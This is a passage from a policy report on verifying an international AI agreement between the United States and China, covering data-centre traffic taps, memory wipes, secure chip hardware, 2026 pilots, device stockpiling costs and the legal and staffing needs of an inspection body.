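| FlexHEG | That a chip followed a set rule; it could also block violations | Only with added hardware, or in new chips | Design stage; new silicon takes more than two years |
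| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation was correct, without a sealed room | Yes, as software | Works on medium-sized models, but slowly |

Traffic limits are the least intrusive option because nobody has to examine what the chips produce. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on communication between chips separated training from serving. In Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the operator divides its chips into small groups, each with just enough bandwidth to serve a model. A router sends requests to groups at random, which makes it harder to chain groups together to train a model. These limits don't reveal which model is running or what it is doing, so they suit a ban on training much better than a limit on automated research.

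Power sensors are also easy to add to existing data centres. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used data on power, memory use, clock speed and temperature to judge whether chips were training or serving a model, and how large the model was. Much of this data normally comes from the operator's own chips, which could report false figures. The verifier could avoid this for power data by installing its own meters, but an operator might still run pointless calculations to make training look like serving. Power data seem most useful as a cheap way to tell inspectors where to look.

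A memory check fills a computer's memory with random numbers. The verifier then requests the numbers at random positions and allows so little time that the computer can return them only if it has stored them. If it has stored them all, it has no space left for a secret model. The operator must fill every device at the same moment, since otherwise it could move a secret model from one device to another.

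Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests of the method. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, the firm wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. From measurements on H200 hardware, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 servers would take about 43 minutes without the disks. Including the disks could increase this to more than 24 hours, but that figure is extrapolated from a single one-terabyte drive, and wiping several drives in parallel might reduce it.

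Amodo had to correct its first results because they left out part of a security requirement. Even the shorter corrected time is much too long for Clymer's proposal to wipe memory every few minutes, though it might suit an occasional surprise check. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish data in one server's memory from data in its neighbour's.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip inside a protective enclosure. The processor checks the chip's work against agreed rules and can stop it. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure can permanently disable the chip. Taps and recomputation detect violations only after they happen, so FlexHEG would be better for a rule that one secret training run could defeat. Its designers wanted a version ready for use by 2027.

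However, both governments would have to trust the secure processor, a problem the tap design avoids. Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. That may be right for a first agreement between the United States and China, since FlexHEG would not cover most existing chips unless they were retrofitted. The case for FlexHEG is stronger if the agreement has to last for decades, or if a government wants to regulate its own companies. New chips take so long to develop that work would have to begin well before anyone knew which kind of agreement was coming.

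A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. If such proofs became fast enough, they could replace the sealed room. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion internal numbers. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, already enough for useful random sampling. Models 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips if the current trend holds. The proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding errors, so they would not close the hidden channel in the model's answers.

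### The 2026 pilots and what remains unproven

Engineers have already used network taps to monitor people who have reasons to hide what they do. The German stock exchange, for example, records trading traffic with 60 taps. But an exchange owns and trusts its taps, while an AI agreement needs equipment that works even when the operator and verifier suspect each other of sabotage.

In 2026, Amodo and Lucid Computing began testing parts of such a system. Amodo's pilot tests taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. It uses a method called DiFR, which checks whether the differences between two answers are small enough to be innocent, rather than requiring an exact match. The pilot should show whether the parts work together on a real AI server, but DiFR would not by itself close the hidden channel in the answers, because it tolerates small differences.

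Lucid's test site uses racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. According to Amodo, the government-funded attackers have technical authority over the test plan, so Lucid cannot choose only attacks that its devices would survive. The attackers must also publish negative findings, which matters because a foreign government would have little reason to believe a developer that published only its successes.

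Amodo's account of the two pilots describes the equipment but gives no results. The firm has published findings on some components, such as the memory tests, and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that it has a working prototype that limits a server tray's bandwidth. But much of the engineering has barely started. *Fides*, an open-source software version of a verification tap, reports that Amodo graded 17 pieces of work needed for taps and recomputation and found only four active. Software such as Fides can test the recording and checking procedure, but not whether an optical splitter weakens a signal too much or an enclosure reveals tampering.

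The gateway also has to become much faster. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Another group has built hardware that cleans message headers at 100 gigabits a second, so the speed is achievable. But only one party had to trust that device, and nobody has yet built a version that rivals can trust.

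It is also unclear what real data-centre traffic contains. Besides requests and answers, the cables carry engineers' remote sessions, software updates, file transfers and equipment readings. The operator would have to explain all of this traffic, because any unexplained part could carry secrets. Cankaya lists the actual mix as an open question, which AI companies could answer now by measuring it.

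A pilot on one rack will reveal little about false alarms. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's training records that an AI chip fails unexpectedly about once in 50,000 hours of use. At that rate, a rack of 100 chips would have one failure about every three weeks. A data centre with 200,000 chips would have one about every 15 minutes, and the verifier would have to distinguish these failures from sabotage and faked failures without halting the operator's business. To find out whether that is possible, a company would need to run the whole system for months in a large data centre that serves real customers.

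## Making, storing and installing the devices

Once engineers have a working design, they still have to get copies of it into perhaps a hundred data centres. Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few years includes building and installing the hardware. Governments can do much of this work before they have an agreement, but some of it requires the other side's participation.

### From a finished design to a working installation

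The work has seven stages:

1. Engineers settle the final design, down to the exact parts. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed whether to build test devices from smart network cards or from FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits an engineer can set after manufacture. The cards are easier to experiment with, but FPGAs are more secure. A successful pilot with network cards would therefore leave the security of the FPGA version untested.
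2. Hostile testers try to defeat the design. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, sign mock agreements with each other and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. The testers should have their own copies of the device, because a state could practise on a replica in secret, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns.
3. Factories make the parts, and technicians assemble and check the devices.
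4. The owners store the devices under guard.
5. Carriers ship them to the data centres.
6. Crews fit the splitters, recorders and enclosures, and search the building for cables that bypass them.
7. Both sides carry out an acceptance test. They send known data through each cable, check that the recorder produces the right hashes, and confirm that nothing can reach the chips by another route.

Governments can finish the first four stages without an agreement, and depots near the largest data centres would shorten the fifth. A willing company could also let crews install the devices early. The acceptance test is much harder to do in advance because it is meant to convince the rival. If American engineers approved an installation in Texas next year, the Chinese government would still want to repeat the test with its own engineers.

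The two governments could at least agree on the test procedure beforehand. Disputes over operating rules helped to delay the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

### What the parts cost and how long they take to arrive

Boundary taps are cheap compared with the data centres they would monitor. For a site with 200,000 AI chips, Cankaya assumes about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals and back, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. This estimate for the taps allows for 100 times the traffic that Cankaya calculated from customers' requests. The gateway that both sides could trust does not yet exist at full speed and may cost more, but even ten times this total would be about 0.1% of the data centre's cost.

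Taps inside the data centre add about 0.2% to 1.5% to its total cost. For a $30 billion site, that is $60 million to $450 million, compared with less than $3 million for taps at the boundary. The 0.2% figure is for taps on the links between groups of 256 chips. Each group is worth about $12 million, and Cankaya budgets $25,000 to tap it, mostly for an FPGA and an optical switch that selects one fibre at a time for recording. Taps deeper in the network cost more, and engineers may have to replace transceivers there as well. He estimates that tapping the storage network, which would show the models and data the chips load, would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's total.

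These figures exclude the sealed room where computers recheck samples of the work. IFP says a rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million, so a room with three racks could cost about $10 million, over ten times as much as the boundary taps. Governments would not need to store those racks in advance, because the operator already has plenty of suitable AI chips.

Delivery times are much less certain than prices. Cankaya gives no delivery times for optical parts, network cards or FPGAs, and lists production speed as an open question. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for supply chains that already exist and can grow quickly, but its target of weeks or months for deployment is not an estimate of how soon a factory could deliver.

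The size of the order gives some idea of where delays might occur. Suppose the agreement covers 100 sites with 200,000 chips each, the same 20 million chips as in the earlier registry example. The parts would be:

| Part | Boundary taps | Taps between groups of 256 chips |
|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 15,000 | 78,000 |
| Transceivers | 30,000 | Depends on the receiver design |
| Optical switches | None | 78,000 |
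| Optical splitters | A small number per site | 20 million |

Splitters are simple and already sold in volume. Cankaya considers the optical switches a potential bottleneck, although rising market forecasts suggest that production may grow with demand. He extrapolated his price of $10,000 to $15,000 per switch from a smaller model that sells for about $5,000. Builders of new AI data centres also buy large numbers of transceivers, so an emergency order would probably compete with theirs. A government could learn a lot by asking suppliers to quote for the boundary parts.

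Devices next to the AI chips would take far longer. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace most of the older ones.

### Four levels of preparation

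A government can stop preparing at any of four levels before an agreement. The costs in the table assume the same 100 sites, each worth about $9.3 billion.

| Level | What remains after the decision | Cost beforehand | Risk of waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested design only | Order parts, produce, ship, install, test | Engineers' pay, plus perhaps tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster | Low, as the knowledge stays useful for years |
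| Design, production contracts and slow-to-arrive parts | Assemble, ship, install, test | Reservation fees and the price of the parts | Moderate, since other buyers could use many of the parts |
| Stored stock | Update, ship, install, test | About $90 million for boundary taps; $2 billion to $14 billion for internal taps | Modest for boundary taps, high for internal taps |
| Empty fittings in data centres | Ship and connect recorders, inspect, test | About 0.1% of a new site's cost for suitable optics | Low, because operators can use the optics anyway |
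| Complete devices in data centres | Inspect, update, test | The price of a stock, plus installation and upkeep | High if the rival will not accept them |

The last two rows are both versions of the fourth level, but they differ enough in cost and risk that governments could sensibly choose one without the other.

The second level is poor value for boundary taps. FPGAs make up $750,000 of the $885,000 cost of each site, so a government that bought them in advance would have paid for 85% of the stock and would still have to wait for assembly. It may as well pay for the rest and have the taps ready. Production contracts suit internal taps better. A government could pay a manufacturer of optical switches to keep capacity available instead of buying 78,000 switches for an agreement that might never exist.

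A tested design is useful even before any devices are produced. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of the boundary gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. If the team finds a flaw at this stage, it can change the design drawing, whereas fixing the same flaw after production could mean opening 15,000 boxes.

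A stock of boundary taps also has a good chance of being useful, because many different rules would require a record of what enters and leaves a data centre. Internal taps are more closely tied to rules on training and depend on the layout of each site's network, so a government that bought them early might find that they didn't suit the agreed rules or the networks.

### How long crews need

If a crew takes w weeks to fit and test one site, and C crews share S sites equally, the whole job takes w × S/C weeks. Nobody has installed a complete system, so the figures here are assumptions. At three weeks a site, 100 sites need 300 crew-weeks of work. If fittings are already in place and a crew needs only one week, the time falls by two thirds:

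| Crews | 100 sites at 3 weeks each | 100 sites at 1 week each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 10 | 30 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 20 | 15 weeks | 5 weeks |

Five crews working with fittings would therefore take only five weeks longer than 20 crews working without them. That matters because crews may be harder to find than parts. Each crew would need engineers whom both governments allow into sensitive buildings.

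A shortage of devices would limit the benefit of extra crews. Twenty crews could equip almost seven sites a week, but if factories delivered enough devices for only four sites a week, the last delivery would arrive in week 25 and the work would end in week 28. A stock of devices built up beforehand would remove that limit. Even with enough devices, failed acceptance tests would add time. If ten sites failed and each needed another three weeks, 20 crews would finish in 18 weeks and five crews in 66.

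Checks can begin at each site as soon as it passes its test, so crews should start with the largest sites. If the 20 largest held half of all the chips, 20 crews could cover that half in the first three weeks. Even with every device in stock, though, those crews would need about two weeks longer than the three-month interim deal in *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* to cover every site.

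### How stored devices go out of date

AI data centres change their cabling every few years, and a stored tap may not work with the new links. According to Cankaya's figures for optical signals, a splitter that diverts a tenth of the light from a current 400-gigabit link gives the recorder roughly 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. The best receiver he found for signals at that rate needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so that might be barely enough. Future 1.6-terabit links would signal twice as fast, and the best receiver he found for that rate needs about 0.33 milliwatts. A recorder built for today's links would probably need an amplifier, which would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link recorded at the same time.

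Copper links are a bigger problem because optical splitters cannot tap them. Nvidia already joins 72 chips with copper inside one rack, and Cankaya expects groups of 576. As these groups grow, less of the traffic will travel over fibre, where stored taps could monitor it.

Encryption could make a tap's recordings useless even if the tap works. Nvidia plans to encrypt more of the traffic between chips with keys that the data centre's operator cannot access. Neither side could then read the recordings unless the agreement required operators to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Cankaya says that most leading AI systems still run on unencrypted internal networks, which is a reason to write this requirement early.

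Boundary taps should last longer, because the traffic they record is light enough for cheap network cards with plenty of capacity to spare.

The best protection against obsolescence is to build devices in separate modules. If the splitter, receiver and processing board connect through standard fittings, technicians can replace only the receiver when a link gets faster. FPGAs help because engineers can load a new circuit when message formats change, although each new circuit would need its own security tests. A government could also replace a quarter of its boundary devices each year, which would cost about $22 million for the 100 sites.

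Commercial buyers could share the expense. Cankaya suggests that companies might use verification to show customers that they are running the AI model they sell. A factory that sold devices to these companies would stay open between government orders and keep updating the devices to work with current cables.

Many existing short links use multimode fibre, which works poorly with passive taps. Replacing it with single-mode fibre usually requires new transceivers too. The industry is already moving to single-mode for its own reasons, so a crew working in 2029 may have fewer links to replace than one working in 2027.

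### Who keeps the devices

Either side could tamper with a device during the years it sits in storage. Tampering could also happen at the factory or during construction. The operator would fear a hidden transmitter, and the verifier would fear a recorder that the operator could switch off or feed with false data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says that a full design would have to protect a device at every stage of its life, but leaves those protections for later work.

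The tap design from the previous section makes storage easier, because the two sides do not have to trust the same processors. Each government can make its own recorders and keep them in its own warehouse until installation. Only the splitters, one-way links and enclosures need joint custody.

As a further precaution, a government could store blank FPGAs and load the circuit shortly before shipping. A saboteur at the chip factory would then know less about where to hide a useful change. The German company Infodas takes a similar approach with a network card approved for secret German, EU and NATO networks, setting the circuit of each FPGA in a secure facility after manufacture.

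Both sides could store the jointly held parts in a depot that they guard together and lock with two sets of seals. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* expresses doubt that anyone will soon make a seal that gives full assurance against a highly capable state, so it proposes adding cameras, sensors and possibly guards of diverse backgrounds. It also recommends parts that crews can swap without stopping the system, so that an inspector can take one to a laboratory at any time.

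Random dismantling is likely to catch widespread tampering but to miss a single altered unit. As with the chip list, a random sample of 300 would probably expose tampering with 1% of the stock, but if one unit in 15,000 had been altered, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including it. The parties should therefore also draw lots to decide which unit goes to which site. If 100 data centres each received the same number of units, a saboteur who needed the altered unit in a particular one would then have a 1% chance of getting it there. The parties could also have recorders from several makers compute the same hashes, which would expose any recorder that gave a different result.

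Complete devices installed before an agreement are the hardest to protect. An operator could study and alter a recorder that spent two years in its building without the verifier's guards, so the verifier would probably insist on replacing it. Splitters and empty fittings lose much less value, because inspectors can examine them on arrival.

Joint custody also requires a Chinese partner. Participants at the Berkeley workshop found that China had essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification, although Chinese researchers contributed to the 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues. Until the Chinese government names people who can hold the second set of seals, Western engineers can publish their designs and set aside untouched samples for later inspection.

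### Downtime, and fitting during construction

Operators may object more to lost business than to the price of the devices. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips serving customers could earn $100,000 a day. A site with 200,000 chips has about 780 such groups, so going offline would cost it about $3.3 million an hour, or around $78 million a day, which is almost 90 times the price of its boundary taps. These figures assume that every chip is earning money, but even a site earning half as much would resist a long shutdown.

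Crews can reduce downtime by preparing the recorders and cable routes while the site runs, then disconnecting one group of machines at a time during planned maintenance. A three-week installation might take each group offline for only a few hours. A faulty boundary tap could still cut off customers whose traffic passes through it, so the system needs a spare path that the verifier also monitors.

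Installing the devices during construction avoids most of this disruption, because the site has no business to interrupt yet. It also costs less. For the internal network, Cankaya estimates that suitable single-mode optics add about 0.1% to the site's cost if the buyer specifies them at the start, and about 1% if crews have to replace everything later. For a $30 billion site, that is $30 million rather than $300 million. A builder could also run outside cables through a few accessible points, keep different kinds of traffic on separate cables, and leave a lockable room with power and cooling for the recorders and sealed computers.

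Every connector or splitter loses some light. Cankaya infers from Meta's data on its own data centres that a splitter taking 10% of the light would measurably increase link failures across a large fleet. A splitter taking 5% would cause fewer failures but give the recorder a weaker signal. Builders could put splitters only on links with light to spare and leave accessible lengths of fibre on the others.

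New construction can quickly raise the share of AI computing capacity that has fittings. If total capacity doubled every year and every new site had fittings, half of all capacity would have them after one year and three quarters after two. Older sites would still need retrofits. A rival might suspect that the builders had hidden a cable in a wall, so the builders should keep photographs and cable plans and leave cable routes open to inspection. During the acceptance test, inspectors could choose sections at random and have them opened.

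### What exists in late 2026

No government or company has announced a stockpile of devices for verifying an AI agreement. A government might have a secret one, but the other side would still need to inspect the shared parts. The nearest public equivalent is the commercial supply of splitters, FPGAs and network recorders that stock exchanges and other firms buy.

The only known equipment is in pilots such as those run by Amodo and Lucid Computing. Neither company has announced a design that has passed hostile testing and is ready to manufacture, so the field has not publicly reached the first of the four levels.

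In August 2026, IFP found that no organisation had a mandate to make verification technology deployable in time, and that most of the promising technologies were not yet working prototypes. Barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side, by what IFP called optimistic measures. It proposed a consortium of government and industry to provide test hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. IFP expects building the data centre to require a series of pilot projects.

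## Preparing inspectors, legal powers and an organisation

Recruiting inspectors and giving them legal powers could take longer than the engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats verification as a technical problem but warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may hinder it before technical limits do.

### What an inspecting body needs on its first day

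An inspecting body has eight basic needs. A country acting alone can prepare part of each, two governments can do more together, and the rest has to wait for a binding agreement.

| Need | One country alone | Two governments together | Only by binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Pass an access law that stays dormant until an agreement activates it | Match the wording of both laws | The duty to admit inspectors |
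| Protection for inspectors | Draft visa and immunity rules | Agree one text | Immunity from arrest and search |
| Protection for secrets | Make leaks a crime; mark sensitive rooms and data | Agree what may leave a site | A duty of secrecy on international staff |
| Procedures | Write and rehearse a manual | Test a shared manual | Make the manual binding |
| Trained staff | Recruit and train | Exchange lists of acceptable people | Appoint them as inspectors |
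| Secure laboratories | Build and equip a room | Examine each other's rooms | The right to use real evidence there |
| Budget | Pay for a national team | Share the cost of exercises | Compulsory contributions |
| Dispute settlement | Name officials who can answer within hours | Rehearse invented disputes | The power to order a remedy |

The access law is probably the slowest of the national tasks. Congress did not pass the law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies until 1998, the year after the convention took effect. A dormant law for AI could avoid a similar delay.

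An American access law would have to deal with companies that refuse entry. The US Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches, so the law should specify what evidence a judge needs for a warrant and how quickly the judge must decide. The law would also need an exemption from export rules. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. A company in Texas could therefore break the law by letting a Chinese inspector see a restricted chip design. China would need matching changes to its secrecy laws.

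Inspectors also need procedures that lead to clear findings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, but that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. An inspector can establish whether a serial number is on a list or a hash matches a record, but a separate panel of experts should judge whether a model is dangerous.

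Narrow questions also protect secrets, which may be why Amodo favours them. Dong makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University. Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

### Powers that exist in late 2026

The European Commission has the most formal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks), test the models itself or through independent experts, ask for source code, and fine developers that refuse. The act covers models offered in the EU, so it may not cover a model that an American or Chinese company uses only in its own laboratory.

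No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, commits them to find and fix safety problems but not to report them to a regulator. The government does have one strong power, export controls. On 12 June 2026 it used them to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew the more widely available one (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls this a de facto licensing system. It controls who may use a model but does not reveal what a laboratory is training.

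Some US states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI developers. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A state could also require independent audits and decide what the auditors may see. But it could not promise China access, because the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

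Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company while it develops a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that evaluators have the same access as employees and be able to test whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold. Whole-lab inspection would need similar access, but the company grants this access and could withdraw it. The two companies also nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

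Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role during development. A newer Chinese framework includes safety checks by developers during training, but it is only guidance. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the government has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most capable models. But many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

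None of these powers gives foreign inspectors access. The public ones come from a government's authority over companies in its own territory or market, and the private ones depend on a company's permission. Regulators could share their findings with a rival government, but that government would then have to trust the state it wanted to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that companies' own reports do not replace external verification.

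### Who would employ the inspectors

Scher and colleagues have the most detailed plan for a new international body. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of almost every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose a different body, which would involve industry, as the OPCW does, and monitor continuously, as the test-ban organisation does. Its monitoring network would use data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services.

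The United States and China could instead inspect each other, as the parties to the INF Treaty did. A more modest option is to extend the work of national regulators, AI institutes and private auditors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on exported chips that could start within about a year. The US government, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out.

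| Route | Staff | Who decides | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Seven technical and administrative divisions under a director-general; no headcount | The US and China, by consensus | Continuous at declared sites; within 24 hours at suspicious ones, up to 20 times a year in each country |
| Uppsala proposal | International inspectors; no headcount | No voting rule; anomalies trigger some inspections automatically | Routine visits to the largest sites, and visits after an anomaly or a state's request |
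| US-China inspections on the INF model | Each country's own inspectors | Each country judges the other | Whatever the two agree |
| National institutes and auditors | Officials, company staff or accredited auditors | National authorities | Whatever domestic law or a contract allows |

The voting rule in MIRI's draft has a serious flaw. Inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence gathering and, as a last resort, act against a violator. But if a country must choose between accepting a refusal and sabotaging a data centre, it has lost most of the benefit of inspections.

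The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. On a council of two, both members would have to vote to stop an inspection. The annual cap of 20 inspections would then limit harassment, but also what inspectors could find. If US intelligence suspected 60 buildings in China equally and one held a secret cluster, 20 inspections would have a one in three chance of reaching it.

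The 24-hour deadline works better for chips than for data. Ten thousand chips fill about 100 racks, and the draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles that leave before the inspection. But an operator could send a one-terabyte model out over a single 100-gigabit-per-second cable in about 80 seconds. Inspectors who want evidence of past work would need records made before the operator received notice, such as the hashes from boundary taps.

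The Uppsala proposal uses automatic triggers because states rarely demand a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful protector. Unusual power use, for instance, could start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it to later work to decide how to set these triggers, which would be difficult. If 1,000 monitored sites each produced one false anomaly a year, inspectors would make about 19 unnecessary visits a week.

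Mutual inspection seems the most practical route for a first agreement between the United States and China. It is the usual arrangement in bilateral treaties, and neither country would have to wait for a new organisation to hire staff or need the other's vote to reach a conclusion. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a think-tank proposal for handling AI incidents, offers a possible structure for the preparation. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and start work in phases.

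Mutual inspection would not be enough for long, because companies in other countries could catch up. Scher and colleagues expect catching up to take perhaps a couple of years. The two countries could therefore write their procedures so that an international body can adopt them later.

Some analysts doubt that even a bilateral agreement is realistic. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US-China talks to remain an exchange of good practice and reject an arms-control-style deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has published a similar argument, that an enforceable agreement is probably out of reach for now and that each country should improve AI safety on its own track. A government could still do the national tasks in the first table, which would suit parallel tracks because neither country would have to wait for the other.

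### Recruiting and paying inspectors

The number of inspectors depends mainly on how often they are on site. The following estimates use the earlier example of 100 large data centres:

| Type of coverage | Assumption | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | Teams of four, each making five visits a month | 80 |
| Resident inspectors | Two at each site in working hours | 200 |
| Constant presence | Two at each site day and night, with five people to fill each post | 1,000 |

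The two smaller figures have precedents. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

Pay would be manageable as long as only some inspectors were AI specialists. Paying 200 inspectors $130,000 each, the top of the range for international inspectors, would cost $26 million a year. Paying them $500,000 each, the bottom of the range for senior frontier engineers, would cost $100 million. But a network technician can check cables and seals, and an experienced auditor can trace chip sales. If 40 of the 200 earned $500,000 and the rest $130,000, the total would be about $41 million a year.

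Existing institutes could supply some of these people but could not pay for them from current budgets. Lee and Hedlin report that the US government's main AI testing centre has $15 million a year and its British counterpart almost $90 million. China has no specialised central body of this kind. The US export-control bureau is also short of money and uses outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that this would not fully close the gap.

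Inspectors also need time to learn the job. An AI engineer may never have handled evidence, and a former nuclear inspector may never have read a training log. Both should practise on real server racks and records, and some must be able to work in both English and Chinese. A joint US-Chinese course would also show early whether each country was sending the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that at a US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent mainly political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade and politics.

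The OPCW's seven-year limit on service is a poor model for keeping specialists because it forces experienced people out. An AI inspectorate could instead limit the time an inspector spends at one company, so that inspectors keep their jobs without becoming too close to the people they inspect.

### Testing whether the body is ready

A government can begin with trials like those suggested earlier for whole-lab inspection, in which a willing company hides violations for inspectors to find. Some trials should contain no violation, because otherwise inspectors could pass by reporting cheating every time. Neither the inspectors nor the staff they question should know whether a trial contains a violation.

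The two countries could then hold a joint exercise at a rented data hall in a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes a precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on techniques for on-site inspection. An exercise does not need a treaty in force. The test-ban commission simulated a full inspection in Jordan in 2014, although the test-ban treaty was not in force. The organisers could protect secrets by using an openly available model, and each side should take a turn as operator and as verifier.

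Timed drills would measure the delay from notice to first finding. The organisers should record when the team leaves, enters the building, receives the records and reaches a conclusion. Suppose travel takes one day, entry one day, sampling two days and analysis three. The first finding would take seven days, and faster analysis could save more time than faster travel. If visas take another ten days, they add more delay than the analysis does. Governments should announce some drills only when the timing starts.

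A few successful trials are only weak evidence that inspectors reliably detect violations. If inspectors find the planted violation in all of n independent trials, the organisers can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 74% for 10 trials, 81% for 14 and 90% for 29. It applies only to violations like those in the trials, so the organisers should keep inventing new ones.

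No government has published a standard for readiness. The checklist below combines deadlines from MIRI's draft with suggested pass marks for a body that would monitor 100 sites with resident inspectors.

| Item | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Right of entry | Both countries have dormant access laws; in a drill, a court rules on a refusal within 24 hours |
| Protection for inspectors | Both governments have agreed the immunity text and can issue every visa within 48 hours |
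| Protection for secrets | Testers posing as inspectors for a week fail to take out any planted secret |
| Procedures | Teams from both countries use the same manual and reach the correct result in 14 trials out of 14 with a violation and 14 out of 14 without |
| Staff | 200 people have passed the course, and each country has accepted enough of the other's inspectors to cover its sites |
| Secure laboratory | Both sides have examined the room, and it gives the correct verdict on a known sample within 24 hours |
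| Budget | Two years of funding are in place, and one party cannot freeze the money |
| Disputes | The accused side acknowledges an invented complaint within 36 hours and answers it within five days |
| Overall speed | Three unannounced drills in a row produce a first finding within seven days of notice |

By late 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced that it had met any of these benchmarks. Either country could begin work on the course, the manual and the laboratory without the other's permission, but the court drill would have to wait for an access law.

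### Guarding against abuse and capture

A standing inspectorate could do harm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification tools, and that published research could help cheats evade them. Spying is the most obvious danger. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. Chinese officials would have good reason to be wary if American engineers asked to attach a device to a data-centre cable.

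MIRI's draft includes some protections for sensitive information. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, the technical body logs access to sensitive data, and both the inspected and the requesting country must approve the members of a challenge team. But another clause weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to give everything it learns to the United States and China. Each could then learn, through the inspectorate, the secrets the other most wants to protect. It would be safer for inspectors to release only agreed facts, such as a chip count or a failed match, and to disclose more only if a dispute requires it.

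The power to stop an operator's work is another danger. Under the draft, verification may include mechanisms that let the council switch off AI chips remotely. A government or hacker that gained control of one could disable AI services used by hospitals and companies along with forbidden research. A first agreement could omit these mechanisms and rely on inspectors, who can report violations but cannot shut down services. If the parties later want a shutdown mechanism, it should require separate keys held by each country.

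The two leading powers could also use the body against everyone else. Under MIRI's draft treaty, only they would vote on the council at first, and they could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other. Other members could suggest changes, and the council could invite some of these members to its debates. To protect smaller countries, the treaty could give them seats on an appeals panel and require the council to publish its reasons for restricting a company or country. The draft already makes the director-general's emergency rule changes expire after 30 days unless the council approves them, and limits a director-general to two four-year terms.

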